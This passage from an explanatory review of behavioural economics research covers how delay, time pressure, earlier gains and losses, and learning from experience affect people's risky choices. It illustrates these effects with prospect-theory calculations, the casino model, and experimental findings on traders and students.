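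A more immediate emotion may also matter. Fumarola and colleagues describe an experiment in which gains and losses affected choices more when people looked at the sure option first. The experimenters suggested that a first impression of gain or loss arouses emotion, but Fumarola and colleagues think the first option may simply supply the initial guess.

### Which choices could be improved

If the investor holds her shares because she would hate to sell them and then see them recover, she may have chosen well by her own standards. Bernheim and colleagues call a choice improvable if a planner with the same information, full knowledge of the person's goals and a perfect ability to pursue them would choose differently. A shortcut can save enough effort to be worth taking and still lead to an improvable choice.

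One test for improvable choices is to compare risky choices with riskless ones, as Oprea did. Bernheim and colleagues also asked people to write down each possible payment and its probability, to test whether they understood their options. In the risky tasks, 11% of these descriptions contained errors. People chose the sure amount 75% of the time when their descriptions were correct and 67% when they were not, so misunderstanding does not explain their risk aversion. But in the riskless tasks, where one answer was always right, the test missed about a quarter of the wrong choices.

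A third test uses people's confidence in their choices. People chose the sure amount in only 43% of the risky choices they rated below 50 out of 100 for confidence, compared with 78% of the others. If low confidence is a sign of error, then the error was taking the gamble, which is the opposite of what the comparison with riskless tasks implies. But when Bernheim and colleagues asked in a further experiment why people lacked confidence, the top-rated reason for half of the risky choices was that they couldn't know what their chosen option would pay. In those cases, low confidence may reflect uncertainty about the outcome rather than doubt about the decision.

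Enke and Graeber disagree with this interpretation. They repeated the survey with 206 people, found the same leading reason, and then asked people what they had meant by it. In 74% of these cases, people said that not knowing how much they would get made them unsure which lottery they preferred. Enke and Graeber accept that low confidence does not reliably identify mistakes. They suggest that anomalies such as probability weighting may be reasonable responses to imperfect knowledge of one's own preferences, rather than mistakes or unusual tastes.

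On this view, a planner who knew no more about the person's preferences than she does might make the same choice. Bernheim and colleagues' planner knows her goals completely, so it might do better. Her choice could therefore be improvable by their definition even if it was the best she could make with what she knows about herself.

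## Delayed payment, delayed resolution and uncertain dates

If the investor with the failing shares keeps them, she may wait months to find out whether the price recovers. Most of the gambles discussed so far involved no such wait. Time can affect a risky choice in four ways: the money may arrive late, the person may learn the result late, the payment date may be uncertain, or the person may have only seconds to decide. These have different effects, so a claim such as "delay makes people take more risks" is true of only some delays.

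### The payment date and the date of the result

Someone who prefers a sure $50 today to a 50% chance of $100 today may choose differently if both options pay in a year. Ordinary impatience cannot explain the change, because it reduces the value of both options in the same proportion. *Risk Preferences at Different Time Periods* (Abdellaoui, Diecidue and Öncüler, 2011) therefore compared lotteries that had the same delay. People took more risks with delayed lotteries than with immediate ones. The delay made their probability weights more optimistic but had no significant effect on the value function.

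Epper and Fehr-Duda (2024), in *Risk in Time*, give an idea of the size of this effect. They use a weighting function proposed by Drazen Prelec,

w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α),

and compare typical parameters for immediate gambles (α = 0.50, β = 0.95) with estimates from an experiment in which people learned the results after three months (α = 0.67, β = 0.76). The table shows the weights these parameters imply.

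| Chance of the better outcome | Immediate gamble | Three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The two sets of parameters come from different people, so the delay may not account for the whole difference. If it does, the delay mainly weakens risk aversion for likely gains. Unlikely gains already get too much weight when they are immediate, and the delay adds little to that weight.

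In the 2011 experiment, people waited for both the result and the money. Kemel and Paraschiv (2023), in *Risking the future?*, controlled for the timing of the result and for discounting, and still found that people took more risks when the consequences were delayed. Again, the main cause was that people weighted probabilities more optimistically.

In *Temporal Risk* (2022), Abdellaoui, Diecidue, Kemel and Öncüler studied how the date people learn a lottery's result affects their choices. The lotteries all paid on a fixed future date, but people learned the result either immediately or later. When they learned it later, they were less sensitive to differences in the probability of winning and more pessimistic about their chances.

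These findings are compatible because the experiments changed different dates. A later payment makes people more willing to take risks, and a later result makes them less willing. When both come later, as in 2011, the effect of the payment date appears to be stronger. Together, the three studies suggest this order:

| Person learns the result | Money arrives | Willingness to take risks |
|---|---|---|
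| Now | Now | Lowest |
| Later | Later | Intermediate |
| Now | Later | Highest |

The order combines separate experiments, so it is an inference and not a direct finding.

Learning a result in stages can also lower a gamble's value, even without a delay. Epper and Fehr-Duda cite an experiment in which people valued a 50% chance of winning 50 at 22.65 on average when the outcome was decided by a single draw, but at 20.72 when it was decided in two stages. The timing of the result may matter less to people who choose for someone else. In *Risk taking on behalf of others*, Cappelen, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) fitted a model with probability weighting to such choices and found no difference in decision processes between their timing conditions.

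Delay seems to make long shots relatively more attractive when people do not know the exact odds. *Delayed risk in individual and social decisions* (2024) reports that people would pay less for long shots than for safer lotteries, but that this gap narrowed with longer delays when the odds were unknown.

Much less is known about losses. The effects on probability weighting described above concern the chance of winning, and they could carry over to losses in two ways. If delay makes people more optimistic about escaping a loss, they would gamble more when losses are delayed. If it instead increases the weight of the largest outcome, whether a gain or a loss, they would gamble less.

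### Why a promised payment may count as a gamble

Epper and Fehr-Duda explain the effect of delay by assuming that nobody is certain a promised future payment will arrive. The payer may default, a letter may get lost or the recipient may die. If a promise survives each year with probability s, a payment due in t years is a gamble that pays with probability s^t. Likewise, a lottery due to pay out in t years with a stated winning chance of p has an actual chance of p × s^t.

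This would make little difference if people weighted probabilities in proportion to their size. But as the 1979 choices between 3,000 and 4,000 showed, dividing the probabilities of two options by the same number makes the riskier one relatively more attractive. Doubt about the future has the same effect on two delayed options. If the decision weight of a sure delayed payment is w(s^t), the weight of a delayed chance p relative to that payment is

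w(p × s^t) / w(s^t),

which is greater than w(p).

For example, suppose that s is 0.9, that value is proportional to money, that the person has no impatience of her own, and that she has the typical weights for immediate gambles. If a 50% chance of $100 pays at once, she values it the same as a sure $45. If it pays in a year, she values it the same as a promise of $58 on that date. She has changed from risk averse to risk seeking, although her value function and weighting function have not changed.

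The same assumption produces declining impatience, which economists call hyperbolic discounting. In this example, a promised $100 is worth $73 if it is due in one year and $65 if it is due in two. The first year of waiting reduces the value by 27%, but the second reduces what remains by only 12%. This pattern comes entirely from probability weighting here, although economists often treat it as a taste for immediate rewards.

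The account also implies that delay should reduce the value of a payment less when the payment is already risky. In the example, a year's delay reduces the value of a guaranteed $100 by 27%, but the value of a 50% chance of $100 by only about 6%. In an experiment by Weber and Chapman, a long delay reduced the value of a guaranteed $100 by 59% and the value of a 50% chance of $100 by 39%. But in *Measuring Time and Risk Preferences in an Integrated Framework*, Abdellaoui, Kemel and colleagues (2018) found that people's extra preference for immediate payments persisted under risk, contrary to some earlier evidence from psychology.

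A further implication is that the value of a delayed gamble depends on whether a person considers the risk or the delay first. Suppose she starts with the risk and asks what sure amount, paid in a year, would be as good as a 50% chance of $100 in a year. If she ignores the delay at this stage, she answers $45. She then judges that $45 in a year is worth $33 today. If she starts with the delay instead, she finds an immediate gamble as good as the delayed one and values it at $43, the same as when she considers risk and delay together. Starting with the risk gives a lower value because she treats the $45 as certain when she equates it with the gamble, then discounts it because the delay makes it uncertain.

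In 2009, Öncüler and Onay found that people valued a delayed 50% chance at an average of 35.9 when they assessed the risk first, 39.8 when they assessed the delay first and 39.6 when they assessed both together. For a 30% chance, the averages were 22.1, 24.4 and 24.1.

Epper and Fehr-Duda kept the preference parameters fixed and looked for the values of s that best reproduced the results of several such experiments. These values ranged from 0.825 to 0.947 a year, which imply plausible levels of doubt. They also surveyed 282 people in German-speaking Switzerland, and 24% said that uncertainty about future payments had influenced their choices. The estimated s averaged 0.77 for this group and 0.87 for the others. The survey shows a correlation, and Epper and Fehr-Duda say the decisive test would be to change people's doubts experimentally.

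The model fits the evidence on late results less well. It predicts that people will value a delayed gamble more if they learn the result on the payment date than if they learn it at once. In the example, the gamble is worth $43 today if she learns the result in a year and $33 if she learns it at once. Some people say they prefer late results, especially for long shots and long delays. But *Temporal Risk* found that late results made people more pessimistic, which should lower the gamble's value. The model also implies that delaying only the payment leaves risk tolerance unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with Kemel and Paraschiv's result. It implies this because, once the result is known, the same doubt applies to a prize and to a sure payment.

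Epper and Fehr-Duda apply the model only to gains. If the same formula and weights held for losses, delay would increase the weight of the larger loss and make people more cautious. If the investor's sale and her gamble were both settled immediately, a 95% chance of losing $10,000 would be as bad as a sure loss of about $8,060, so she would hold rather than sell and lose $9,000. If both were settled in a year, the gamble would be as bad as a promised loss of about $9,350, so she would sell. In reality, she must choose between a loss now and a possible loss later. The delay then only favors holding, because a later loss is less certain and may also feel less pressing.

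### Uncertain dates

Timing risk is uncertainty about when a known outcome will arrive. A traveler may know that a bus will come but not whether it will take five minutes or twenty, and a seller may know how much a customer owes but not when the customer will pay.

The standard theory of discounting predicts that people will like uncertainty about when a payment will arrive. Suppose $100 is worth $80 today if it arrives in one year and $64 if it arrives in two. A coin toss between getting it today and getting it in two years is worth $82 on average, which is better than a certain wait of one year. Discounting by a constant proportion removes less value with each further year, so arriving a year sooner adds more value than arriving a year later takes away. Yet in most earlier experiments, people preferred the certain date. Probability weighting can explain this preference. If the 50% chance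 of getting the money today has a weight of only 0.42, the coin toss is worth about $79, which is less than the $80 value of the certain date.

Most of those experiments used even odds, so they could not test the fourfold pattern. Researchers in Dalian, China, used probabilities from 10% to 90% in an experiment with 183 students. In the timing tasks, students expecting 100 yuan in 50 days chose between a certain change in that date and a gamble on a larger or smaller change. An earlier date counted as a gain and a later date as a loss. The experimenters paid each student according to one randomly selected choice.

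The students' choices showed the fourfold pattern for dates as well as for money:

| | Payment may come sooner | Payment may come later |
|---|---|---|
| Large change unlikely | Gamble on a much earlier date | Accept a certain short delay |
| Large change likely | Take a certain, smaller speedup | Gamble to escape a long delay |

The students made their choices in lists, which may have contributed to this result. Lists strengthened the fourfold pattern in the experiment by Bouchouicha and colleagues. Each list here ran in equal steps from just below the worst outcome to just above the best, and the computer allowed only one switch between options. Students who switched at a random row would therefore have seemed to overvalue unlikely speedups and undervalue likely ones. Students also varied a great deal, and many were risk averse in some choices and risk seeking in others.

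Participants seemed to be loss averse for money but not for time. The estimated loss-aversion factor for money was about 2. The equivalent for time, the lateness-aversion index, was below 1, which would mean that a delay matters less than a speedup of the same length. One student explained that 50 days was already so long that a further delay made little difference, while an earlier payment would be a pleasant surprise. A late payment is also still a gain of 100 yuan, unlike a monetary loss.

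But the experiment could not measure the index reliably. In the researchers' model, a payment that arrives t days late keeps a share δ^(λt) of its value, where δ is the daily discount factor for delays and λ is the lateness-aversion index. A δ of 0.99 with a λ of 1 therefore gives almost the same values as a δ of 0.98 with a λ of 0.5. The estimated λ was low, but the estimated daily discounting was heavier for delays than for speedups, which partly offsets the low λ. The students were also risk averse overall when a gamble could make the payment either earlier or later. For these reasons, the researchers drew no strong conclusion about whether people mind delays less than they enjoy speedups.

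### Payments on several dates

Many investments, jobs and insurance policies pay or cost something on more than one date. For these cases, cumulative prospect theory needs an extra rule for whether to apply the probability weights before or after adding up the payments.

The time-separation method applies prospect theory to each date separately, then discounts and adds the results. The present-value method first adds up the discounted values of the payments within each possible stream, then weights the probabilities of whole streams.

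Suppose a fair coin decides between 60 now and nothing later, or nothing now and 60 later. Assume that value is proportional to money, that there is no discounting and that a 50% chance has a weight of 0.42. Under the time-separation method, each date offers a 50% chance of 60, so the prospect is worth

0.42 × 60 + 0.42 × 60 = 50.4.

Under the present-value method, both streams are worth 60 and the person is certain to get one of them, so the prospect is worth 60. The time-separation method treats her as if she disliked a risk that disappears once she adds up the payments.

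The methods agree when good results on different dates occur together. If heads pays 60 on both dates and tails pays nothing, both methods give 0.42 × 120, or 50.4. Without probability weighting, they always agree.

Andreoni, Feldman and Sprenger (2017) tested the methods in *A Stream of Prospects or a Prospect of Streams* by adding the same future gamble to two options. Suppose a person can have either $10 for certain in a week or a 50% chance of $20 in a week. Whichever she chooses, she also gets a separate 90% chance of $19 in four weeks. Under the time-separation method, the extra gamble adds the same value to both options, so it can't affect her choice.

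Under the present-value method, adding the future gamble can change her choice. With the 1992 weights, no discounting and value proportional to money, the certain $10 is worth $1.59 more than the gamble on $20 without the future gamble. Adding the future gamble reduces this difference to about $0.52. The risky option now gives her a 95% chance of getting something on at least one date. The increase from 90% to 95% adds much more weight than she loses when her chance of the best result falls from 50% to 45%. Someone who was close to indifferent at first would switch to the risky option.

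Andreoni and colleagues used their 144 students' choices in ordinary gambles to predict the effect of the extra gamble. If the students used the present-value method, the extra gamble would change the preferences of 70% of them in a particular direction. Preferences changed in about half of the cases, but the direction matched the prediction only about as often as expected by chance. Changes were just as common in another part of the experiment, where the present-value method predicted almost none. Andreoni and colleagues concluded that people had used the time-separation method and made random errors.

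An earlier experiment by Andreoni and Sprenger gave contrary evidence, as the 2017 paper acknowledges. People divided a sum between an earlier and a later payment. In one condition both payments were certain, and in the other each had an independent 50% chance of being paid. The time-separation method gives the two payments equal weight within each condition, so it predicts the same division in both, but people divided the sum differently.

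Lampe and Weber (2021), in *Intertemporal Prospect Theory*, compared how well the two methods predict valuations. Participants from a panel representative of the Dutch population each made 48 decisions about lotteries that could pay or cost money immediately, in three months and in six months. One third of the lotteries involved only gains, one third only losses and one third both. For each lottery, the participant moved a slider to show what sure amount, received or paid on all three dates, would be as good as the lottery.

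Lampe and Weber estimated the value, weighting and discount functions from 36 lotteries on which the present-value and time-separation methods agree. They then used the estimates to predict answers to 12 lotteries on which the methods disagree. The present-value method had the smaller squared error in all 12 combinations of formulas they tested. Depending on the combination, it fit 81% to 89% of participants clearly better, while the time-separation method fit at most 10% clearly better.

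The predictions were still poor. In one of the combinations, the present-value method's average error was between 23% and 30% of the range of possible answers. If people answered at random, always predicting the middle of the scale would give an average error of 25%. So even if the present-value method is the better of the two, it may not be much use for predicting one person's answer.

The experiment was also difficult. Lampe and Weber used rules set in advance to exclude people who reported confusion or inattention, or who answered very quickly, which left 100 of the 378 who finished. They report that the full sample leads to the same conclusion about the two methods. Only 27 of the 100 could win money from their choices, and all losses were hypothetical.

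Andreoni and colleagues' extra gamble was the same whatever people chose, so it would have been easy to ignore. They ran further tests to rule this out, but Lampe and Weber object that seeing the related lists one after another encouraged participants to answer consistently. In Lampe and Weber's own lotteries, the payments on different dates usually depended on each other, and adding them up was a natural way to simplify the problem. People may well evaluate linked payments and separate risks differently. For linked payments, the present-value method has better support.

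In Lampe and Weber's estimates, probability weighting was about as strong for losses as for gains, the value functions were almost straight and the loss-aversion factor was close to 1. Leaving out probability weighting made the predictions clearly worse, but leaving out both loss aversion and the curvature of the value function made almost no difference. With one set of their estimates, a 10% chance of gaining €100 is worth about €26 and a 90% chance about €68. The same chances of losing €100 are as bad as sure losses of about €25 and €70. These values show the whole fourfold pattern. But people used the slider to value a lottery, not to choose between two options, and the pattern is often weaker in direct choices.

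### Seconds to decide

The time available for a decision matters even if the outcome is immediate. *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments with about 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria. Participants chose between a sure gain or loss and a 50% chance of a larger one, and their choices could affect their pay. Some had to answer within seven seconds, while others had to wait seven or 20 seconds before answering. The last experiment, in Innsbruck, also included a group with no time constraint.

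| Share of choices for the gamble | Seven-second limit | Forced wait | No time rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains, all experiments | 61% | 67% | |
| Losses, all experiments | 53% | 46% | |
| Gains, last experiment | 60% | 59% | 64% |
| Losses, last experiment | 45% | 40% | 45% |

Overall, people in a hurry gambled less for gains and more for losses than people forced to wait, so their reflection effect was stronger. The result for losses appeared in all four experiments, but the result for gains did not appear in the last one. In that experiment, people with no time rule gambled on losses as often as those in a hurry, so the difference for losses seems to come from the forced wait making people more cautious.

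Time pressure also made answers less consistent. As the sure amount rose, between 17% and 29% of people under pressure switched back and forth between it and the gamble, compared with 3% to 15% of those who had to wait. Random answers alone could change how often people gamble, so Kirchler and colleagues estimated noise and risk attitudes separately. In the combined data, the exponent of the value function for gains was 0.89 under pressure and 0.92 after a wait. For losses, it was 0.77 under pressure and 0.85 after a wait. An exponent of 1 would mean risk neutrality in their model, so waiting brought people closer to risk neutrality. Time pressure had no detectable effect on loss aversion.

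In two smaller experiments, Kocher and colleagues found that a four-second limit reduced gambling on losses, did not affect gambling on gains and increased loss aversion. The comparison group had no time limit and did not have to wait before answering. Kirchler and colleagues add that the shorter limit may have produced more random answers, which the earlier study did not separate from changes in risk attitude.

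Kirchler's results suggest that the investor might be somewhat more likely to accept the sure loss and sell if her trading app made her wait 20 seconds before confirming that she wanted to hold her shares. In Innsbruck, the wait reduced gambling on losses by about six percentage points, but the losses were at most €10 and the chance of avoiding them was 50%, not 5%.

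## Earlier outcomes and learning from experience

The investor with the failing shares paid more than they are worth now, may once have planned to sell at a smaller loss, and may have watched other companies fail or recover. The fourfold pattern, however, describes a single gamble with stated odds and a known reference point. In a series of gambles, the reference point may move after each result, and people may have to learn the odds from the results.

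### After a win or a loss

Thaler and Johnson (1990), in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, studied how an earlier win or loss changes the next choice. The table below shows three of their problems. Prospect theory makes two predictions for each, depending on whether people measure gains and losses from their starting level or from their new level after the win or loss. The predictions use the 1992 medians.

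| Earlier result | Choice | Took the gamble | Prediction if the reference point stays | Prediction if it moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won $30 | Even chance of gaining or losing $9, or no change | 70% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Lost $30 | Even chance of gaining or losing $9, or no change | 40% | Gamble | Refuse |
| Lost $30 | One-in-three chance of gaining $30, or a sure $10 | 60% | Gamble | Take the $10 |

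Greater willingness to gamble after a win is called the house money effect, after the casino's name for its own money. Schneider, Kauffman and Ranieri (2016), in *The effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking*, describe Thaler and Johnson's explanation that people treat a further loss as a smaller gain until the winnings are gone, so loss aversion doesn't apply. But this doesn't fully explain the 70%. With the 1992 medians, someone who still measures outcomes from what she had before the win would give up about $1.60 of her $30 to avoid the $9 gamble, because a 50% chance of winning gets a weight of only 0.42.

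The third problem shows the break-even effect, in which people who are behind find a gamble especially attractive if it could recover the whole loss. That fits a reference point that has stayed at the starting level, but most people refused the second gamble, which fits one that has moved. Because neither assumption predicts both majority choices, Thaler and Johnson proposed that people combine an earlier result with the present options in some problems but not in others. This fits the answers better but makes the theory harder to test unless a researcher can say in advance when people will combine the two.

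Bettors at the racetrack behave in a similar way. *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?* reports that they made riskier bets after winning, mostly with the money they had won, and bet cautiously after losing. They also wanted to break even, but this did not necessarily make their bets riskier.

### Losses on paper

Other studies have found more risk taking after losses, or less after gains. Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, proposed that the effect of an earlier loss depends on whether it has been realized, meaning that money has changed hands. A loss on paper, such as a fall in the price of shares the owner still holds, can be reversed.

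Participants in his main experiment could bet up to $2 in each of four rounds. A die gave them a one-in-six chance of winning seven times the bet, and otherwise they lost it. After the third round, one group settled up, and anyone who was behind took the lost money out of an envelope and handed it back. The other group only saw how much they had lost. Among people who had lost all three rounds, those with paper losses raised their bets in the fourth round and those with realized losses lowered them.

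Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020), in *Closing a mental account*, repeated the experiment in euros with 203 people and also examined those who had won at least once. The table shows how much the average bet changed between the third and fourth rounds.

| | Result still on paper | Result realized | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imas, after losses | +23 cents | −15 cents | 38 cents |
| Merkle and colleagues, after losses | +4 cents | −12 cents | 16 cents |
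| Merkle and colleagues, after gains | +13 cents | −9 cents | 22 cents |

In the replication, the effect for losses was less than half its original size and not statistically significant, while the effect for gains was significant. People with paper gains almost never bet more than they had won, as the house money effect would predict.

Merkle and colleagues explain both effects with a mental account, in which a person adds up related gains and losses separately from the rest of her money. While the account is open, she measures outcomes from its starting level, so a small loss after a paper gain only reduces the gain, and a win after a paper loss could bring her back to zero. Once she has paid or collected the money, she closes the account and her reference point moves to her new level of wealth, so the next loss counts in full.

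People with realized losses bet 22 cents less in the fourth round than they had in the first. If closing the account had only reset their reference point, they would have bet the same amount in both rounds. The loss seems to have made them more cautious even after they had accepted it.

The realization effect may also require a low chance of winning. Merkle and colleagues found no significant effect for gains or losses when they gave 304 other people lotteries with even odds, or with a likely small gain and an unlikely large loss. Nielsen (2019), in *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, also found little difference between paper and realized results when the large outcome was an unlikely loss. People took more risk after gains and less after losses, whether the results were paper or realized.

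Selling the shares would turn the investor's paper loss into a realized one. Investors tend to sell winning shares too early and keep losing shares too long, a pattern called the disposition effect. Merkle and colleagues cite an experiment by Weber and Camerer in which the effect became much weaker when a computer sold everyone's shares after each period, so that anyone who wanted to keep a losing share had to choose to buy it back.

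### The casino model

Some people plan to stop when they are losing but then keep going. The economist Nicholas Barberis showed in 2012 that CPT can produce this reversal without any change in a person's tastes. In his casino model, a gambler can make a series of fair bets and may leave after any of them. Throughout the visit, her reference point is the amount of money she brought with her.

Suppose she can bet $10 on a fair coin up to five times. Let the exponent of her value function be 0.95, her loss-aversion factor 1.5 and her γ 0.5 for both gains and losses. This makes her less loss averse than the 1992 medians, but her probability weighting is stronger. Call the value of gaining $10 one unit. A 50% chance has a weight of 0.354, so a single bet is worth

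0.354 − 1.5 × 0.354 = −0.18,

and she refuses it.

Now suppose that she plans to leave as soon as she is $10 behind, and otherwise to play all five rounds. The coin is still fair, but the plan gives her this prospect:

| Final result | Probability | Decision weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gain $50 | 3.1% | 0.131 |
| Gain $30 | 12.5% | 0.098 |
| Gain $10 | 15.6% | 0.061 |
| Lose $10 | 68.8% | 0.430 |

The plan has an expected value of zero, as every plan does, but its outcomes are positively skewed, with a likely small loss and an unlikely large gain, like a lottery ticket. Under prospect theory, the gains add 0.94 to the plan's value and the loss subtracts 0.65, so the plan is worth about 0.30 and she enters the casino.

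She loses the first bet. If she leaves as planned, she has a sure loss of $10, which she values at −1.5. If she bets once more and then leaves, she has an even chance of losing $20 or breaking even, which she values at about −1.02, so she stays.

She would not have included that extra bet in her plan, because it would have lowered the plan's value from 0.30 to 0.07. The bet would have reduced her overall chance of losing money from 69% to 44%, but the weight of that chance would have fallen only from 0.43 to 0.33. It would also have added a 25% chance of losing $20, with a weight of 0.27. The certainty effect applies only after she has lost, when the same bet reduces her chance of a loss from 100% to 50% and the weight of that chance from 1 to 0.35.

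The reversal also happens when she is winning. Suppose she is $40 ahead with one bet left, which she had planned to make. When she entered, the $50 prize had a probability of 3.1% and a weight more than four times that. Now its probability is 50% and its weight is 0.354. Leaving with $40 is worth 3.73 and betting is worth 3.47, so she leaves.

A gambler who foresees all this may stay out of the casino unless she has a way to commit to the plan, while a naive gambler, who doesn't foresee it, goes in. The model's predictions also depend on its parameters. With the 1992 medians, this five-round plan is worth −0.45, so a person would enter only if the game were longer, which would allow a more skewed plan.

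### The gambler who never stops

In *Until the Bitter End*, Ebert and Strack proved the stronger result that a naive CPT investor keeps postponing her decision to stop, whether she is winning or losing, if the market offers a rich enough set of strategies.

This happens because she can always find another skewed plan. Suppose an asset's price moves up and down with no expected gain or loss, and she plans to sell once she has lost $1 or gained $99. She has a 99% chance of the loss and a 1% chance of the gain. With the 1992 medians, the gain contributes 3.15 to the plan's value and the loss −2.13, so she holds the asset. If the price falls, she doesn't sell, because a new plan with a small possible loss and a much larger, unlikely gain is now more attractive than stopping. She can repeat this until she is bankrupt.

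The proof relies on strong assumptions. The investor never learns that she abandons her plans, she can trade at any moment, prices move continuously, and there is no final date. She also can't leave any part of the decision to chance. *Randomized Strategies and Prospect Theory in a Dynamic Context* (2014) shows that a naive investor may stop if this last assumption is dropped. Ebert and Strack present their result as a problem for the theory, since real people do stop. They conclude that probability weighting and naivety together give unrealistic predictions in many settings.

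*Optimal Stopping in a Dynamic Salience Model* (Dertwinkel-Kalt, 2023) presents a different theory that can also explain why people take such gambles. In this theory, a person exaggerates the probability of the outcomes that differ most from her current wealth. This makes a plan with an unlikely large gain attractive, even if it loses money on average. Abandoned plans are therefore not evidence for CPT's formula in particular.

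### Plans compared with actual choices

Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, tested the casino model with records from 187,521 traders at an online brokerage. When opening a position, traders had to set a loss and a gain at which it would close automatically, but they could change these limits later. 46% of traders usually set the loss limit closer than the gain limit, 32% usually did the opposite, and 22% usually kept the brokerage's default of equal distances.

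Traders then did the opposite of what their limits implied. They most often responded to a losing position by moving the loss limit further away, and to a winning one by selling before it reached the gain limit. After adjusting for borrowed money, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.9 percentage points wider than its loss limit. By the time it closed, the loss limit was 5.5 points wider than the gain limit.

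Traders may have changed their minds because they learned something about the market, so Heimer and colleagues also ran an experiment with 295 people. Each bet was an even chance of winning or losing 50 cents. One group could make a single bet, and another could make up to 26 and stop after any of them. A third group could also make up to 26 but first had to set limits that they could not change.

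The share of people who made the first bet was at least 20 percentage points higher in the groups with 26 bets than in the group with one. It was 13 points higher with binding limits than without them, which suggests that some people knew they might not keep to a plan. Of those who set binding limits and played, 84% set a loss limit that was closer than their gain limit. On average, the gain limit was more than three times as large as the loss limit. But people without limits were over 20 points more likely to continue after losing the first bet than after winning it.

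The casino model predicts this pattern. In a further test, Heimer and colleagues told people that the expected value was zero whatever plan they followed, and about as many played as before (96% and 95%). So a mistaken belief that stopping early after losses improves the odds doesn't explain why they entered.

Limits that people could change were less useful. As many people chose to play with them as with binding limits, but most then abandoned them. A trading app that invites users to set a loss limit but lets them change it may therefore lead some people to take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

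These results seem to conflict with those of Merkle and colleagues, who found no increase in bets after paper losses at even odds. One difference is that Heimer's participants could stop only by ending the game and accepting the loss. Merkle's participants could bet nothing in any round and, unless it was the last, still have a chance to recover in the next. People may be more reluctant to accept a loss permanently than eager to make a larger bet.

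### How often people see results

Whether a person takes a risk can also depend on how often they check the results. Heimer and colleagues give the example of a gamble with an even chance of gaining $2 or losing $1. The chance of a net loss is 50% after one play, 25% after two and 12.5% after three.

Suppose a person has a loss-aversion factor of 2.25, and for simplicity that she weights probabilities correctly and values money in proportion to its amount. One play is worth

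0.5 × 2 − 2.25 × 0.5 × 1 = −0.125,

so she refuses it. If she sees only the combined result of two plays, she has a 25% chance of gaining $4, a 50% chance of gaining $1 and a 25% chance of losing $2. This is worth

0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 − 2.25 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.375,

so she accepts. If she sees the plays one at a time and counts from a new reference point after each, they are worth −0.25 in total. Economists call this combination of loss aversion and frequent evaluation myopic loss aversion.

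Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters tested the idea in 1997. Students could bet part of their money in each of nine rounds on a lottery with a one-in-three chance of winning two and a half times the bet. Some chose a bet and saw the result every round. Others fixed their bets for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result. The second group bet about two thirds of their money on average, and the first group bet about half. Michael Haigh and John List found in 2005 that the effect was larger among professional traders in Chicago than among students.

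The laboratory finding that people bet more when they see results less often may not carry over to ordinary investing. In a more realistic 2017 study, John Beshears and colleagues had people invest in real funds over a year and found that seeing returns less often did not make them put more money into shares. The laboratory experiments had changed both how often people saw results and how often they could adjust their bets.

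Myopic loss aversion can't explain why Heimer's participants preferred 26 bets to one. They saw the result of every bet, and combining fair bets doesn't reduce losses relative to gains the way combining favorable bets does. The investor's shares have a negative expected return compared with selling, so checking the price less often wouldn't make holding them a better gamble.

### Habits carried from losses to gains

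Experience with one kind of gamble may affect choices about another. In *Carryover of domain-dependent risk preferences in a novel decision-making task*, Shapiro, Price and Mitchell (2020) had 498 students look briefly at a picture and then find it among four similar ones. Before learning whether they were right, they chose between a safe and a risky option. On gain trials, they could take 5 points, or get 10 if they were right and none if wrong. On loss trials, they could give up 5 points, or lose 10 if they were wrong and none if right. The points had no cash value.

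Some students faced 100 trials of only gains or only losses, while others switched from one kind to the other after 50. Students who began with losses took more risks on later gain trials than students who had faced only gains (Cohen's d = 0.57, or a little over half a standard deviation). Students who began with gains took somewhat fewer risks on later loss trials than students who had faced only losses, but this difference was not significant (d = 0.24).

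In a second experiment, 407 students switched after only 20 of 100 trials. Starting with losses again had the larger effect (d = 0.68), and the effect of starting with gains was now just significant (d = 0.28). In both experiments, students were about equally accurate and confident in either order, so accuracy and confidence don't explain the differences in risk taking.

A habit or state of mind that outlasts the losses seems to explain this better than a fixed reference point does. A fixed reference point could explain part of it, because a student who has lost points is still behind when the gain trials begin and may gamble to recover them. But in the second experiment, a student would typically have lost about 100 points in the first 20 trials and won them back in roughly the next 20, and the effect was still large over all 80 gain trials. Students who had faced only losses also described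 themselves afterward as more willing to take risks in everyday life than those who had faced only gains, though nobody had asked them beforehand.

Every group chose the risky option more than half the time, so the students' preferences did not strictly reverse between gains and losses. The risky option was slightly better on average than the safe one because students identified the right picture on 55% of trials. When gain and loss trials were mixed, students took about as much risk on gains as on losses, close to the level of students who faced only losses.

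Other experiments have produced conflicting results about what carries over. Schneider, Kauffman and Ranieri mixed a fixed set of gambles with others that offered only gains or only losses. People became more cautious about the fixed set when the other gambles offered gains and less cautious when they offered losses, and both effects lasted after the other gambles were removed. Shapiro and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yechiam, Zahavi and Arditi in which risk attitudes did not carry over in either direction, but how often people switched between options did. People switched more when losing. A person's measured attitude to gains may therefore be different right after a series of losses than on another day, but researchers can't yet predict by how much.

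### Odds learned by trying

Few people who buy shares or drive to work know the exact odds of each outcome. They learn about the odds from earlier outcomes. The description-experience gap is the difference between the choices people make when they are told the odds and those they make when they learn them from experience.

Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, describe an experiment by Hertwig and colleagues on a choice between a sure $3 and an 80% chance of $4. One group read the odds, while another could try each option as often as they liked before making one choice that counted. The second group chose the gamble much more often than the first. When the same amounts were losses, the second group chose the gamble much less often than the first. In both cases, the second group acted as if they gave the 20% chance of a zero outcome less weight than the first group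 did.

If people underweight unlikely outcomes strongly enough, the fourfold pattern reverses. They prefer a sure amount to a small chance of a larger gain, and they risk an unlikely loss instead of insuring against it. They gamble on a likely gain, and they accept a smaller certain loss to avoid a likely larger one.

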